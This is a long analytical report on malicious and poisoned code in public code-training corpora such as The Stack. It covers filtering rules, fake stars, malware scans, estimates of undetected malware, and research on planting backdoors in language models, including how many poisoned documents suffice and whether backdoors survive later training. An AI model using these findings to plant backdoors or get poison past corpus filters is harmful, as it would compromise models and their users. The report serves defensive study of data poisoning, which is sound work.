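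The finished training set has 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories, or about 4.9 trillion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads). It contains only 14% of the full corpus by volume, but includes at least one file from 77% of the corpus's repositories. The ten repositories in the dataset's online preview include a calculator, a practice navigation bar and two personal portfolios, and nine of the ten have fewer than 20 commits. These repositories may not be typical, but probably few of them had a reviewer.

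The file-type rule removes the most files. Hugging Face lists 43.9 billion files in the full corpus but includes the text of only 15.6 billion. Of the rest, 13.5 billion were binary, too large or not regular files, and 14.8 billion were text whose language the software did not recognise. The rule against binary files would have excluded the test files that held most of the xz backdoor.

The dataset accepts only code under a permissive licence, which lets people reuse the code with few conditions. This rule can exclude a carefully reviewed project if its maintainers chose a stricter licence. It should exclude the Linux kernel, for example, because anyone who distributes a modified kernel must share the source code on the same terms. An attacker can satisfy the rule by choosing a permissive licence.

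According to BigCode's *The Stack*, the first version of the dataset excluded repositories with no detectable licence, which were about 81% of the total. Versions 2 and 3 include unlicensed code, so uploaders no longer have to attach a licence to get a file into the corpus.

Hugging Face estimates what fraction of the distinct five-token sequences in two files appear in both, and treats the files as near-duplicates if the fraction is at least 0.7. Suppose someone copies the photo-sharing project and deletes a ten-token permission check from its album page. If the original page had 1,000 distinct sequences, the two versions would share 986 out of 1,004, a similarity of 0.98. The corpus would keep only one version, from whichever repository had more stars.

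This rule usually helps. The original project probably has more stars than the altered copy, so the rule would keep the maintainers' version and drop the copy. But if the flaw is in the popular project, the flawed version can replace clean copies from less popular ones. The rule also depends on software working as intended. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the team building v3 found a bug that had made v2 discard too many files.

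The quality rules remove files with very long lines, large blocks of encoded data or signs that a program generated them. These rules may remove some malware by accident, since attackers often disguise code as encoded text. They wouldn't remove the altered album page, or sample projects that demonstrate an obsolete way to protect passwords. Hugging Face also replaces passwords, IP addresses and other personal information with placeholders, which might hide the address of an attacker's server but leaves the rest of the malware in place.

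Some repositories contain copies of other people's packages, which is one way malware from a registry can reach GitHub. Hugging Face labels files that appear to be third-party copies but does not list removing them as a step. A developer who trains on the dataset could use the label to exclude those files.

### How much of the code anyone has reviewed

The Stack v2 came with a smaller collection of pull requests, and maintainers' decisions did affect which ones were included. Lozhkov and colleagues started with about 300 million pull requests, including reviewers' comments. They removed those opened by bots and those that nobody had approved or merged, then filtered the rest by length and content, which left about 3.3 million. These supplied 19.5 billion of the 913 billion unique tokens used to train the largest StarCoder2 model, or about 2%.

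Even inclusion in this collection doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the code, because pull requests that maintainers open and merge themselves also qualify. The Stack v3 doesn't include pull requests.

AI developers also build training exercises from merged bug fixes. The model starts with the repository as it was before the fix and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. These exercises also depend on a maintainer's decision to accept the original fix. But that decision covers only the fix, and the model may read much more of the repository during the exercise.

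The best figures on review of ordinary code come from popular packages, where Imtiaz and Williams found that only 11% of updates were fully reviewed. Even for popular packages, that figure may be too high, because they could analyse only 73.6% of the 33,895 updates they selected. In 17.0% of cases, the repository had no label showing which commit the release came from, and in another 7.9% they couldn't find the repository or confirm it was the right one. Maintainers who don't keep such records may also be less likely to review code.

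The share is probably much lower across GitHub as a whole, where very roughly one repository in nine has had a closed pull request. Among research software repositories, 43% have a single contributor. Together, these figures suggest that a large part of any broad corpus comes from people working alone.

GH Archive, one of the two archives that Hugging Face used to list repositories, also records pull request reviews. Lozhkov and colleagues used these records to assemble their collection, so a corpus builder could use them to label code that somebody had approved.

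When they selected discussions from GitHub's issue pages, where people report bugs and suggest features, they did treat a second person's involvement as a sign of quality. They kept conversations between two or more users, but kept those with a single user only if the text was fairly short. They had no similar rule for source code.

### Selecting code by its stars

Stars are easier to count than reviews, and they might roughly indicate which projects other people have looked at. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li et al., 2023) tested whether stars are also useful for choosing training code. It compared small models trained on Java, JavaScript and Python files from The Stack v1, including one trained on all the files and another trained only on files from repositories with at least five stars.

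The filter removed 69% of the data by volume, and more than 40% of the files were in repositories with no stars at all. The model trained on the remaining files was worse at programming. In one test, the models had to reproduce a missing line of code exactly:

| Language | All repositories | Five or more stars |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 64% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 61% | 57% |
| Python | 42% | 37% |

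In another test, the models had 100 attempts to write a working function. The share of problems they solved fell by three to six percentage points when the training data came only from starred repositories.

The smaller amount of data might explain part of the difference. But the gap appeared early in training, which suggests that the selection also mattered. *OpenCoder* (2024) describes a similar comparison with slightly larger models and advises against the filter, noting that it can make the data less varied.

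Neither experiment measured security. A corpus of starred projects might contain less malware even if it produced a weaker model. Still, these results give builders a good reason not to limit a corpus to popular projects, which are most likely to have several maintainers.

GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched five and a half years of GitHub activity for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred one repository and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same repositories at around the same time.

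Researchers found about 6 million suspected fake stars on GitHub. They counted a repository as a probable buyer if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 fake stars and these made up over half of that month's stars. Fake stars also had to make up more than 10% of the repository's total. They found 18,617 repositories that met these criteria.

He and colleagues found that 90% of these repositories were no longer on GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of other repositories with at least 50 stars. They infer from the names that most of the deleted repositories spread malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools, but they couldn't confirm this because the code was gone.

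Fake stars made up at most about 1% of stars given in any month, but they were concentrated in a small number of repositories. In July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign.

For 84% of these repositories, fewer than ten days passed between the first and last recorded activity. If GitHub deleted such a repository after ten days, a crawler that visited every two years would have about a 1.4% chance of copying it. The actual chance may be higher, because a repository can stay online after activity stops.

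Some repositories certainly stayed online longer. He and colleagues examined a random sample of about 580 of the 1,783 repositories that were still available and classified 131 as spam or phishing. If the sample was representative, there were about 500 in total. A crawler could have copied these, and under v3's rules their stars would have made them more likely to be kept over near-duplicates.

The sellers often required customers to buy at least 50 stars, ten times the number v3's crawler required of a fork. The researchers' method also couldn't detect very small purchases. Five stars are little evidence that anyone has checked the code, though requiring them may be a convenient way to exclude abandoned forks.

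### What malware scanners remove

The three versions of The Stack differ in how their builders dealt with malware:

| Version | Check | Files removed |
|---|---|---|
| v1.2 (2023) | A malicious-code detector on Hugging Face's platform | 654 |
| v2 (2024) | The virus scanner ClamAV, with extra signatures | 59,442 out of 654 million |
| v3 (2026) | No malware scan among the listed steps | Unknown |

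(The 654 in the first row and the 654 million in the second are a coincidence.)

*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) explains that volunteers helped remove the 654 files before v1.2 was released. The paper warns that the dataset might still contain undetected malicious code, and BigCode described the list of flagged files as "not exhaustive". Hugging Face gives a similar warning for v3. It may have run a scan without mentioning it, but users have no reason to assume it did.

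The builders used different tools for v1 and v2, so the large increase between them doesn't show that GitHub had become more dangerous. The v2 scan removed about one file in 11,000, a rate of about 91,000 per billion.

ClamAV works mainly by comparing files with signatures, patterns that analysts have taken from known malware. If someone uploads a known virus to GitHub, the scanner can recognise it even in a repository that nobody has reported. Some signatures match a family of similar programs. But malware that analysts have never seen, or that an attacker has rewritten enough, may not match any signature.

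A signature scanner would almost certainly miss both the photo project's planted vulnerability and the sample projects' obsolete password method, because neither is known malware.

The v2 scan's results suggest it was much better at finding some kinds of malware than others. One signature for VBScript, an old Microsoft scripting language, accounted for 11,876 matches, equal to a fifth of the number of files removed. Two of the ten most common signatures had "Spam" in their names, so some of the files may have been saved junk emails.

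Python is one of the most common languages in the dataset, but it wasn't among the ten with the most flagged files. The tenth had 547, so the scanner flagged at most 547 Python files. The researchers who studied malicious PyPI packages also collected 2,355 malicious Python projects from GitHub. Many of those projects may have been gone before the builders of v2 could copy them. Even so, the low number of flagged files probably reflects the scanner's signatures more than the safety of Python code.

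The age of the signatures also affects how much malware a scan finds. Lozhkov and colleagues used an extra set from 16 November 2023, which couldn't include malware that analysts first identified in 2024. Scanning the same files again with newer signatures would probably find more. The crawl for The Stack v3 ended before the mass infections of 2026, such as Megalodon, so a builder who crawls GitHub now is likely to collect more malware from stolen accounts.

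Corpus builders could use more sensitive detectors than registries can. In the PyPI trial, the most sensitive setting caught about 90% of the known malicious releases but also flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. Deleting every flagged release without checking would have harmed honest developers. A corpus builder can discard every flagged file without checking because this doesn't break anyone's software.

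Removing code that a malware detector flags could also remove harmless installers and security tools, which often resemble malware. A model trained on the remaining code might then be worse at writing them. A detector designed for whole packages might also work less well on individual files. But losing a tenth of the data would be a modest change for corpus builders who already discard 86% of it by volume.

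### Flaws that maintainers had already fixed

A corpus can contain a vulnerability years after maintainers have fixed it. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) searched The Stack v2 for files with such vulnerabilities. They used World of Code, a research collection with the history of nearly all public projects.

Git calculates an identifier from each file's contents, so identical copies have the same identifier in every repository. For each file in v2, the researchers looked for a commit in any project that replaced that exact version with a newer one. They counted the change as a bug fix if its description contained words such as "fix" or "error". If the description included a CVE number, which identifies a publicly known vulnerability, they counted the old file as vulnerable.

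They examined the full dataset and a smaller training set with fewer duplicates and only 17 main programming languages. Most of the percentages come from a random sample of one in 128:

| | Full dataset | Smaller training set |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| A newer version exists | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| The newer version fixes a bug | About 3.0% | About 1.5% |
| No change since the file's creation | 58% | 53% |

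Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the whole smaller set for known vulnerabilities. They found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, that someone had replaced in a commit mentioning a CVE number. The commits mentioned 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

Half of the commits that replaced outdated files were from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before the September 2023 copy of GitHub that v2 used. The builders had taken the latest version of each repository, so the old files were presumably still on the default branches of other projects. Developers often copy a file into their own project and never update it, even after the original maintainers fix a flaw.

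Most of these flaws were probably honest mistakes, but the same thing can happen with a planted one. If the photo project's maintainers restore the missing check, their repository will be safe for the next crawl, but anyone who copied the flawed album page may still have it. Removing near-duplicates helps if the corrected version comes from the most popular repository, which may be one reason the smaller set had fewer outdated files. The comparison is rough, though, because the two file lists overlapped by only 26%, when the larger set should have contained all of the smaller one.

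The number of vulnerable files could be too high, because a commit that fixes a vulnerability may also change harmless files, such as tests. It could also be too low, because many developers fix vulnerabilities without mentioning a CVE number, and the method can't find a flaw that nobody has fixed. The researchers checked 20 of the supposed bug fixes by hand and found three that weren't clearly fixes.

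They suggest that files with no later changes probably had few users, because the first version of heavily used code is rarely free of errors. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence. A short file may have needed no changes.

It can also be hard to tell which maintainers were responsible for a file. About 15% of the files in the full dataset had appeared in more than one project. For two-thirds of these (about 61 million files, or a tenth of the dataset), v2 listed a different project from the one where the file first appeared. Someone checking whether a file had been reviewed might therefore ask the wrong maintainers.

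Copying also brought in at least 2.9 million files from projects with restrictive licences, which the dataset's builders had meant to exclude. Some Linux kernel code may have entered the dataset this way, through repositories whose owners had copied a file without its licence. The kernel's reviewers had probably checked that code, but they could not control which version people copied or whether anyone later updated the copies.

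### What AI companies disclose about their code

The Stack may differ from the training data of the most capable models, whose developers disclose much less. In 2024, Lozhkov and colleagues wrote that the companies behind GPT-4 and Gemini had not published details of how they developed these models. The developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder had released their models but not their training data. Hugging Face still says that most code models are trained on data that their developers never release.

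*Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Nvidia and JetBrains trained models on earlier versions of The Stack. This gives outsiders some idea of what those models may have learned, though a company can add other data or apply its own filters.

A large AI company could afford to check code much more thoroughly than the volunteers behind The Stack v1, for example by using its own models to look for malware and unsafe code. But unless the company publishes its methods and results, outsiders can't tell whether its corpus is cleaner. Public datasets attract criticism partly because researchers can examine them, so their known problems aren't evidence that private ones are better.

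### What happens after the original is gone

Deleting a repository before a crawler arrives is an effective way to keep it out of a training corpus. BigCode collected the names of 220.9 million repositories for The Stack v1, but only 137.4 million were still accessible when it tried to copy them. Most of the other 38% had probably disappeared for reasons unrelated to malware.

A crawl can take months. BigCode downloaded the files for v1 between November 2021 and June 2022, so they reflect GitHub at different times. Malicious code that maintainers removed in March 2022 could still have entered the corpus if the crawler reached their project in February rather than April.

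Deleting a file from its original repository doesn't automatically remove it from a corpus that already includes it. The owner can ask the corpus's builders to leave it out of future versions, but few people do. Before the deadline for v1.1 of The Stack, Ben Allal and colleagues received nine requests covering 299 repositories, 138 of which were in the dataset. For v2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed 1,561 repositories at the request of 91 users and organisations.

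The opt-out process is designed for developers who don't want AI companies to use their work. For v1, BigCode required anyone requesting removal to prove they had contributed to the code. A maintainer whose account had been stolen could probably do this, but an attacker who published malware under their own name would have no reason to request its removal. A security researcher who found that malware would need to persuade the dataset's builders some other way.

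Li and colleagues point out that a request to remove one repository from The Stack doesn't remove the same code from repositories that have copied it. The full version of v3 makes this easier to fix because, for each file, it lists every repository in the dataset that contains an identical one. It also records the commit each repository's files came from, which could help builders find code from a known attack. Finding copies that differ even slightly requires a separate search, though the labels for near-duplicates would help.

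The builders have less control over copies that people have already downloaded. BigCode's terms require users of The Stack v1 to replace their copy with the latest usable version, and BigCode promises to email them when that version changes. It has no obvious way to check whether they comply. People downloaded *The Stack dedup*, a version of v1 with fewer duplicates, about 20,000 times in one month.

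The Stack v2 contained only identifiers for its files, so users had to download the text separately from Software Heritage. If Software Heritage had removed a malicious file, new users could not have downloaded it there. The Stack v3 includes the text, which is more convenient for training but means that every full download is an independent copy. Hugging Face can remove a file from the next release, but not from a company's servers or from a model already trained on it.

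## Estimating how much malicious code goes undetected

A dataset's builders can remove malicious code only if somebody has identified it. Counts of malicious code include only what has been discovered, so each is a lower bound on the true total if everything counted really is malicious. OpenSourceMalware's list of repositories with PolinRider malware did well in a random check, but Orchid's count of 10,000 relies on a script that searched for a pattern.

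If a search finds a fraction *s* of the malicious code that exists, the total is the number found divided by *s*. Suppose a scanner finds 100 malicious files. The total is 200 if the scanner catches half of all malicious files and 10,000 if it catches 1%. The correct total can't be determined from the scanner's results alone. Montaruli and colleagues could set an upper limit on *s* in their PyPI trial only because other people had also been looking for malicious releases. Their detector caught 92 of the 216 known malicious releases, so *s* was at most 43%.

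A planted vulnerability can stay out of the count of malicious code even after someone finds it. If a developer restores the missing check on the photo project's album page and publishes a security notice, the notice will almost certainly describe the flaw as a mistake. Ohm and colleagues point out that malicious and vulnerable code can be technically identical, differing mainly in the developer's intent.

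Evidence of intent usually comes from outside the code. The University of Minnesota researchers revealed their own experiment, and the stray character in xz looked like sabotage because Jia Tan had also planted a backdoor. Without the backdoor, anyone who found that character would probably have assumed it was a typo and fixed it.

The smaller training set of The Stack v2 contains about 20,000 files that developers elsewhere had replaced while fixing a known vulnerability. If one in 1,000 of those flaws was deliberate, the set has about 20 planted vulnerabilities, and if one in ten was, it has about 2,000. The files contain no evidence of which figure is closer to the truth.

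### Three lower bounds

Three of the best counts give these shares:

| What researchers counted | Found | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub repositories with PolinRider malware | 7,609 | 224 million repositories in The Stack v3 | 0.003% |
| Files that a malware scan removed from The Stack v2 | 59,442 | 654 million files | 0.009% |
| Malicious PyPI releases that one detector caught (2.48 a day for 37 days) | 92 | 91,949 releases | 0.1% |

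These figures might suggest that malware is about 30 times as common on PyPI as on GitHub. But the three shares measure different things.

One difference is that PolinRider is counted in repositories, while the v2 scan counted files. A repository counts as infected even if only one of its files contains malware. The Stack v3 includes the text of 15.6 billion files, so if each PolinRider repository had one malicious file, PolinRider would account for about one file in two million. That share would be nearly 200 times lower than the share of files that the scan removed from v2.

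The searches also covered different malware. PolinRider is a single campaign, while the v2 scan looked for anything that matched its signatures. The PyPI trial probably caught little or none of PolinRider. According to The Hacker News, SafeDep saw no evidence that the attackers had distributed the campaign's new Python malware through PyPI or npm.

The PyPI share also covers new releases, including any that PyPI soon deleted, while the v2 share covers files still available when someone copied them.

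Another problem with the PolinRider share is that its two numbers come from different years. The count of infected repositories dates from November 2026, but the crawl for The Stack v3 ended on 7 August 2025. Some evidence suggests that the campaign began in February 2025, in which case it would have overlapped with the crawl period by about six months. Most of the known infections probably came after the crawl, and the corpus could contain none of them. The 0.003% is therefore only a rough indication of how common this malware was on GitHub in late 2026.

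Researchers could replace the estimate with a measurement by looking up the known infected repositories in Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full*, the unfiltered version of the corpus, and counting how many of the copies already contained the malware.

Even for one campaign on one date, the total depends on what researchers count. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that in November 2026 attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that the malicious code ran in just over 1,800 repositories. These are 0.03% and 0.0008% of 224 million repositories. A builder who copies default branches would instead need to know how many repositories had the code on that branch when the crawler arrived.

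### How much is present at one time

A crawler copies whatever is there when it visits, so a corpus builder needs to know how much malicious code is available at a given moment. If malicious packages arrive at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the answer:

number present = arrival rate × mean time to removal

For example, if three malicious packages appear every day and each stays up for ten days, 30 are available on any given day.

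Montaruli's detector caught 2.48 malicious releases a day, and the malicious packages in Ohm's collection went a mean of 209 days before being publicly reported. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about 518 malicious releases on PyPI at any moment. Using all 216 known malicious releases, or 5.84 a day, raises the estimate to about 1,220.

The 209 days is the weaker of the two numbers. It describes packages from 2015 to 2019 and measures the time to a public report rather than to removal. There doesn't seem to be a comparable average for recent years, only individual cases, and the answer depends heavily on which of these is typical:

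| Assumed mean time to removal | Where the figure comes from | Present at 2.48 a day | Present at 5.84 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 minutes | The malicious arrayref release, 2026 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 42 days | Two GitHub repositories that Orchid reported, 2026 | 104 | 245 |
| 209 days | Ohm and colleagues, 2015–2019 | 518 | 1,220 |
| 429 days | A MALFEX release that was still up, 2026 | 1,064 | 2,505 |

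In either column, the highest estimate is about 7,000 times the lowest. The 42-day figure is also uncertain, because it runs from Orchid's report to GitHub's removal of the repositories. The attackers kept replacing the latest commit with an identical one every few hours, so Orchid couldn't tell from the commit date how long the repositories had been distributing malware.

None of these cases is likely to be typical of all malicious packages. If registries removed 90% of malicious packages after a day and the other 10% after 429 days, the mean lifetime would be about 44 days. At 2.48 arrivals a day, about 109 malicious packages would be present at any time, on average, and all but two or three of them would be long-lived. Removing malware from popular packages within minutes protects many users, but it hardly changes how much malware a crawler collects if malicious code in obscure packages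 stays up for a year.

The formula also leaves out malware that nobody ever finds. These packages are never removed, so they accumulate without counting toward the measured average time to removal. Even when Montaruli's team let the detector flag 30% of harmless releases, it missed eight of the 216 malicious ones. Other people had found those eight, but if malware that hard to detect arrived at the same rate and nobody else noticed it, PyPI would gain about 79 permanent malicious releases a year. After seven years, they would outnumber the 518 from the original calculation.

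Malicious packages don't arrive at a steady rate, either. Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of their 174 packages belonged to groups that shared malicious code or depended on one another. The attacker behind the largest group published its 36 packages in two waves, 11 within 15 minutes and 25 within half an hour. The releases that Montaruli's detector caught came from only 22 campaigns. With so few campaigns, chance alone could easily change the daily rate by a fifth.

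Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an attack that took place entirely on 18 May. Spread over a year, 5,561 repositories is about 15 a day. If every owner took ten days to remove the code, the formula would give about 152 infected repositories at any moment. That average is correct over many crawls, but a corpus often comes from just one. A builder who copied all of GitHub on a single day would have collected either thousands of infected repositories or none, depending on the date.

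PolinRider has also spread in bursts. According to ThreatRoundup, attackers hit 2,040 repositories in 11 days, or about 185 a day. If they kept up that rate and each repository stayed infected for six weeks, about 7,800 would be infected at once. If each infection were removed after a week, the number would be about 1,300. The 7,800 estimate is close to the 7,609 that researchers had found by November, but this is probably a coincidence. The six-week figure comes from two repositories in an unrelated campaign, and those 11 days may have been unusually busy.

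### Capture and recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two searches. To count fish, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose 100 repositories are infected but nobody knows the total. One search finds 40 of them. A second search finds 50, of which 20 were already on the first list. Since the first list included 40% of what the second search found, it probably included about 40% of all the infected repositories, and 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The general formula is:

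estimated total = finds in search 1 × finds in search 2 ÷ finds in both

OpenSourceMalware listed 1,951 PolinRider repositories in April 2026, and its July search found 2,417. Only two repositories were in both sets. The formula gives 1,951 × 2,417 ÷ 2, or about 2.4 million infected repositories, which is more than 1% of the number in The Stack v3.

Two shared repositories would be too few for a precise estimate even in ideal conditions. A third would have reduced the estimate to 1.6 million, and having only one would have doubled it to 4.7 million. The 95% range is about 650,000 to 19 million.

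The conditions were far from ideal. The method assumes that the same repositories are infected throughout, and that being on one list doesn't affect a repository's chance of being on the other. Neither was true for PolinRider, for several reasons:

- **New infections.** The attackers were active during the 89 days between the two counts. A repository that they infected in May couldn't have been on April's list.
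- **Removals.** Some owners cleaned up their repositories, deleted them or made them private. Suppose only 20 of April's 1,951 were still infected and visible in July. The July search would then have found two out of 20, or 10%, which implies about 24,000 infected repositories in July instead of 2.4 million.
- **Different searches.** For the April list, the researchers ran ten kinds of search, each for a different trace of the malware. If they designed the July search to cover what they had missed, a tiny overlap is what they should have expected, however many infections there were.

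OpenSourceMalware's figures for repository owners confirm that the estimate is wrong. The April list had 1,047 owners and the July list had 1,219, but the combined total was only 2,152, so 114 owners must have been on both. If 2.4 million repositories had been infected, with about two per owner, the lists should have shared only about one owner.

Applying the formula to repository owners gives about 11,200 owners, or some 23,000 repositories. This is about a hundredth of the first estimate, although both come from the same two searches. It is also unreliable. New infections push the estimate up. Malware that keeps spreading from the same developer's computer pushes it down, because that developer is more likely to appear on both lists.

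The method can also greatly underestimate the total. In an earlier 80-day trial on PyPI, Montaruli and colleagues ran two versions of their detector, which caught 242 and 246 malicious releases. Together they caught 254, so 234 must have been caught by both. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of 254, but the researchers knew of 354. The two versions had almost the same design and tended to miss the same malware, so the large overlap didn't show that they had found nearly everything.

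A better study would apply two unrelated methods to a single snapshot, such as the full version of The Stack v3. The copies in it would stay the same between the two searches, even if someone infected or cleaned up the original repositories. The result would still leave out malware that neither method could recognise.

### A published estimate for PolinRider

In April, OpenSourceMalware estimated that PolinRider had infected 2,000 to 3,000 repositories by the middle of that month, compared with the 1,951 it had found. The researchers didn't show a calculation, but they listed reasons their searches had missed some. For example, search engines take time to add new code and can't show repositories that owners have deleted or made private.

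One of their observations allows a rough check of the published range. The attackers had numbered one set of infections up to 59, but the search engine Sourcegraph returned only 38 of them. If every missing number was a real infection, Sourcegraph missed 36%. If the other searches missed the same share, the 1,951 known repositories would imply a total of about 3,000, which matches the top of the range. This is weak support because most of the known repositories came from GitHub's own search engine, which may have missed a larger or smaller share.

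The July search provides another check on the estimate. If no more than 3,000 repositories were infected in mid-April, at most 1,049 of them were missing from the list. The July search found 2,415 new ones, so the attackers must have infected at least 1,366 of these after the April count. That is about 15 a day, which is plausible for a campaign that later infected 185 a day.

The estimate therefore still holds, but it could be too low. If most of the repositories found in July were already infected in April, the true number in April was over 3,000. GitHub's public push records could show when these repositories were infected, at least where researchers can identify the malicious push.

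### What is known about each kind of poisoned code

All of these figures are for malware, and there doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how many planted vulnerabilities remain undiscovered. The total number of security flaws is an upper limit, but nobody knows that number either. The limit can be useful for a small, well-examined set of code. Kernel developers re-reviewed 435 commits connected with the University of Minnesota and found that about 15% had been faulty, so at most about 15% could have contained a planted flaw that the reviewers were able to recognise. The real share was probably far lower, and the figure doesn't apply to code in general because the commits all came from people at one university.

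The amount of model-targeted poison in public code is even harder to estimate, because malware scanners don't look for it. A lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it is rare. If 1,000 poisoned projects existed and each had a one in 1,000 chance of being recognised, there would still be a 37% chance that none had been.

| Kind of code | Known | Bounded | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7,609 repositories in one campaign, 59,442 files removed from The Stack v2, and 216 malicious PyPI releases in 37 days | At least 0.2% of new PyPI releases in the trial, and roughly 0.009% or more of the files in v2 before the scan | How much the scans missed, and the mean time to removal today |
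| Planted vulnerabilities | A few cases where other evidence revealed the intent, such as the sabotage in xz | No more than the total number of security flaws, which is itself unknown | What share of apparent mistakes are deliberate, and how long planted flaws last |
| Model-targeted poison | No published count for public repositories | No useful upper or lower limit | How much exists, where it is, and how much has entered training corpora |

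## How much planted code it takes to change a model

Nobody knows how much public code was planted to poison models, but researchers have trained models on text they poisoned themselves to measure how much poison it takes to change a model. The best-known result is that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough, however large the corpus. If this is also true of code, a corpus builder can't rely on a huge volume of good code to dilute the bad code.

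### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment of this kind. They tried to plant a backdoor in a model, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. They chose a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the cue and write normally otherwise.

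Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models usually train on more text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text and repeated each combination three times.

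Planting 100 documents didn't produce a working backdoor in any model, but planting 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. This more than 20-fold difference in share had little effect on the result.

Two other tests gave similar results. In one, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a cue. How reliably it switched depended on the number of poisoned examples it had seen rather than their share of the data, which varied from 0.1% to 5%. The other test involved fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

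Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these backdoors would survive the further training companies give a model before release. They tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more examples. Anthropic wrote in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for planting flaws in code, which earlier researchers had found harder than producing gibberish.

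### What survives later training

After a model has learned from a large corpus, its developers usually fine-tune it and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They choose the data for these stages themselves, so it is probably cleaner than public text. This later training could weaken or remove a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models on general web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agents run an attacker's command.

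The backdoor survived. Given 32 attempts at each request, the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A second version, with a different kind of cue, worked for only 10.5% of requests even in the largest model. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

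In the largest model's corpus, 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. The researchers also tried smaller amounts. In all five runs with 250 documents, the backdoor never worked after the later training. These are some of their other results, all for the second version:

| Parameters | Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Requests for which the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|---|
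| 0.6 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The failures with 250 documents don't contradict the 2025 study. Teaching a model to run a particular command is harder than teaching it to produce gibberish, and these models also went through later training. The documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with about 1,700 in the 2025 study. The last row of the table is the closest match in total length to the original 250 documents, and the backdoor worked occasionally there.

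The table doesn't clearly support either the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data as the deciding factor. The first three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents, but the backdoor worked far more often in one of them, and that model didn't have the highest share. Chance may explain much of this, because each row is a single run. When the researchers trained the largest model three times with 0.1% poison, the second version's success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

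Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success at 0.1% generally rose with model size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite when they trained models to favour one company over its rival without any secret cue. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. The kind of behaviour planted may therefore matter as much as model size.

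The best evidence on whether later training removes backdoors from coding models comes from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor directly in three existing models instead of poisoning a corpus. The backdoor worked every time at first, but after fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. Clean training greatly weakened the backdoor, but a company that relied on it alone would have released three models that still had one.

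### Count against share

Before the 2025 study, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Suppose reviewers and filters together stop 99% of poisoned files. The number of files that an attacker has to publish depends heavily on which assumption is right:

| Files in the corpus | If the attacker needs 0.1% of them | If the attacker needs 250 |
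|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 million | 25,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 billion | 25,000 |

If an attack's success depends on the share of training files that are poisoned, a larger corpus dilutes the poison, and a gate that stops 99% of planted files makes an already difficult attack nearly impossible. If success depends on the number of poisoned files, the size of the corpus gives no protection, and the same gate fails against anyone who publishes 25,000 files, because the 250 that get through are enough. Against someone who publishes a million, the gate would have to stop more than 99.975% of them.

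Blocking only some poisoned files also helps less if an attack's success depends on their number rather than their share of the training data. Suppose maintainers stop a fifth of all poisoned files. The poisoned share falls by a fifth, and any harm that depends on share may fall by a similar amount. But an attacker who needs a fixed number of files and published 1,000 would still have 800 in the corpus, more than three times as many as they need.

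Both assumptions may be right, for different kinds of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of its training data grew. They found approximately this relationship:

loss of quality ≈ *C* × (poisoned share)^*a*

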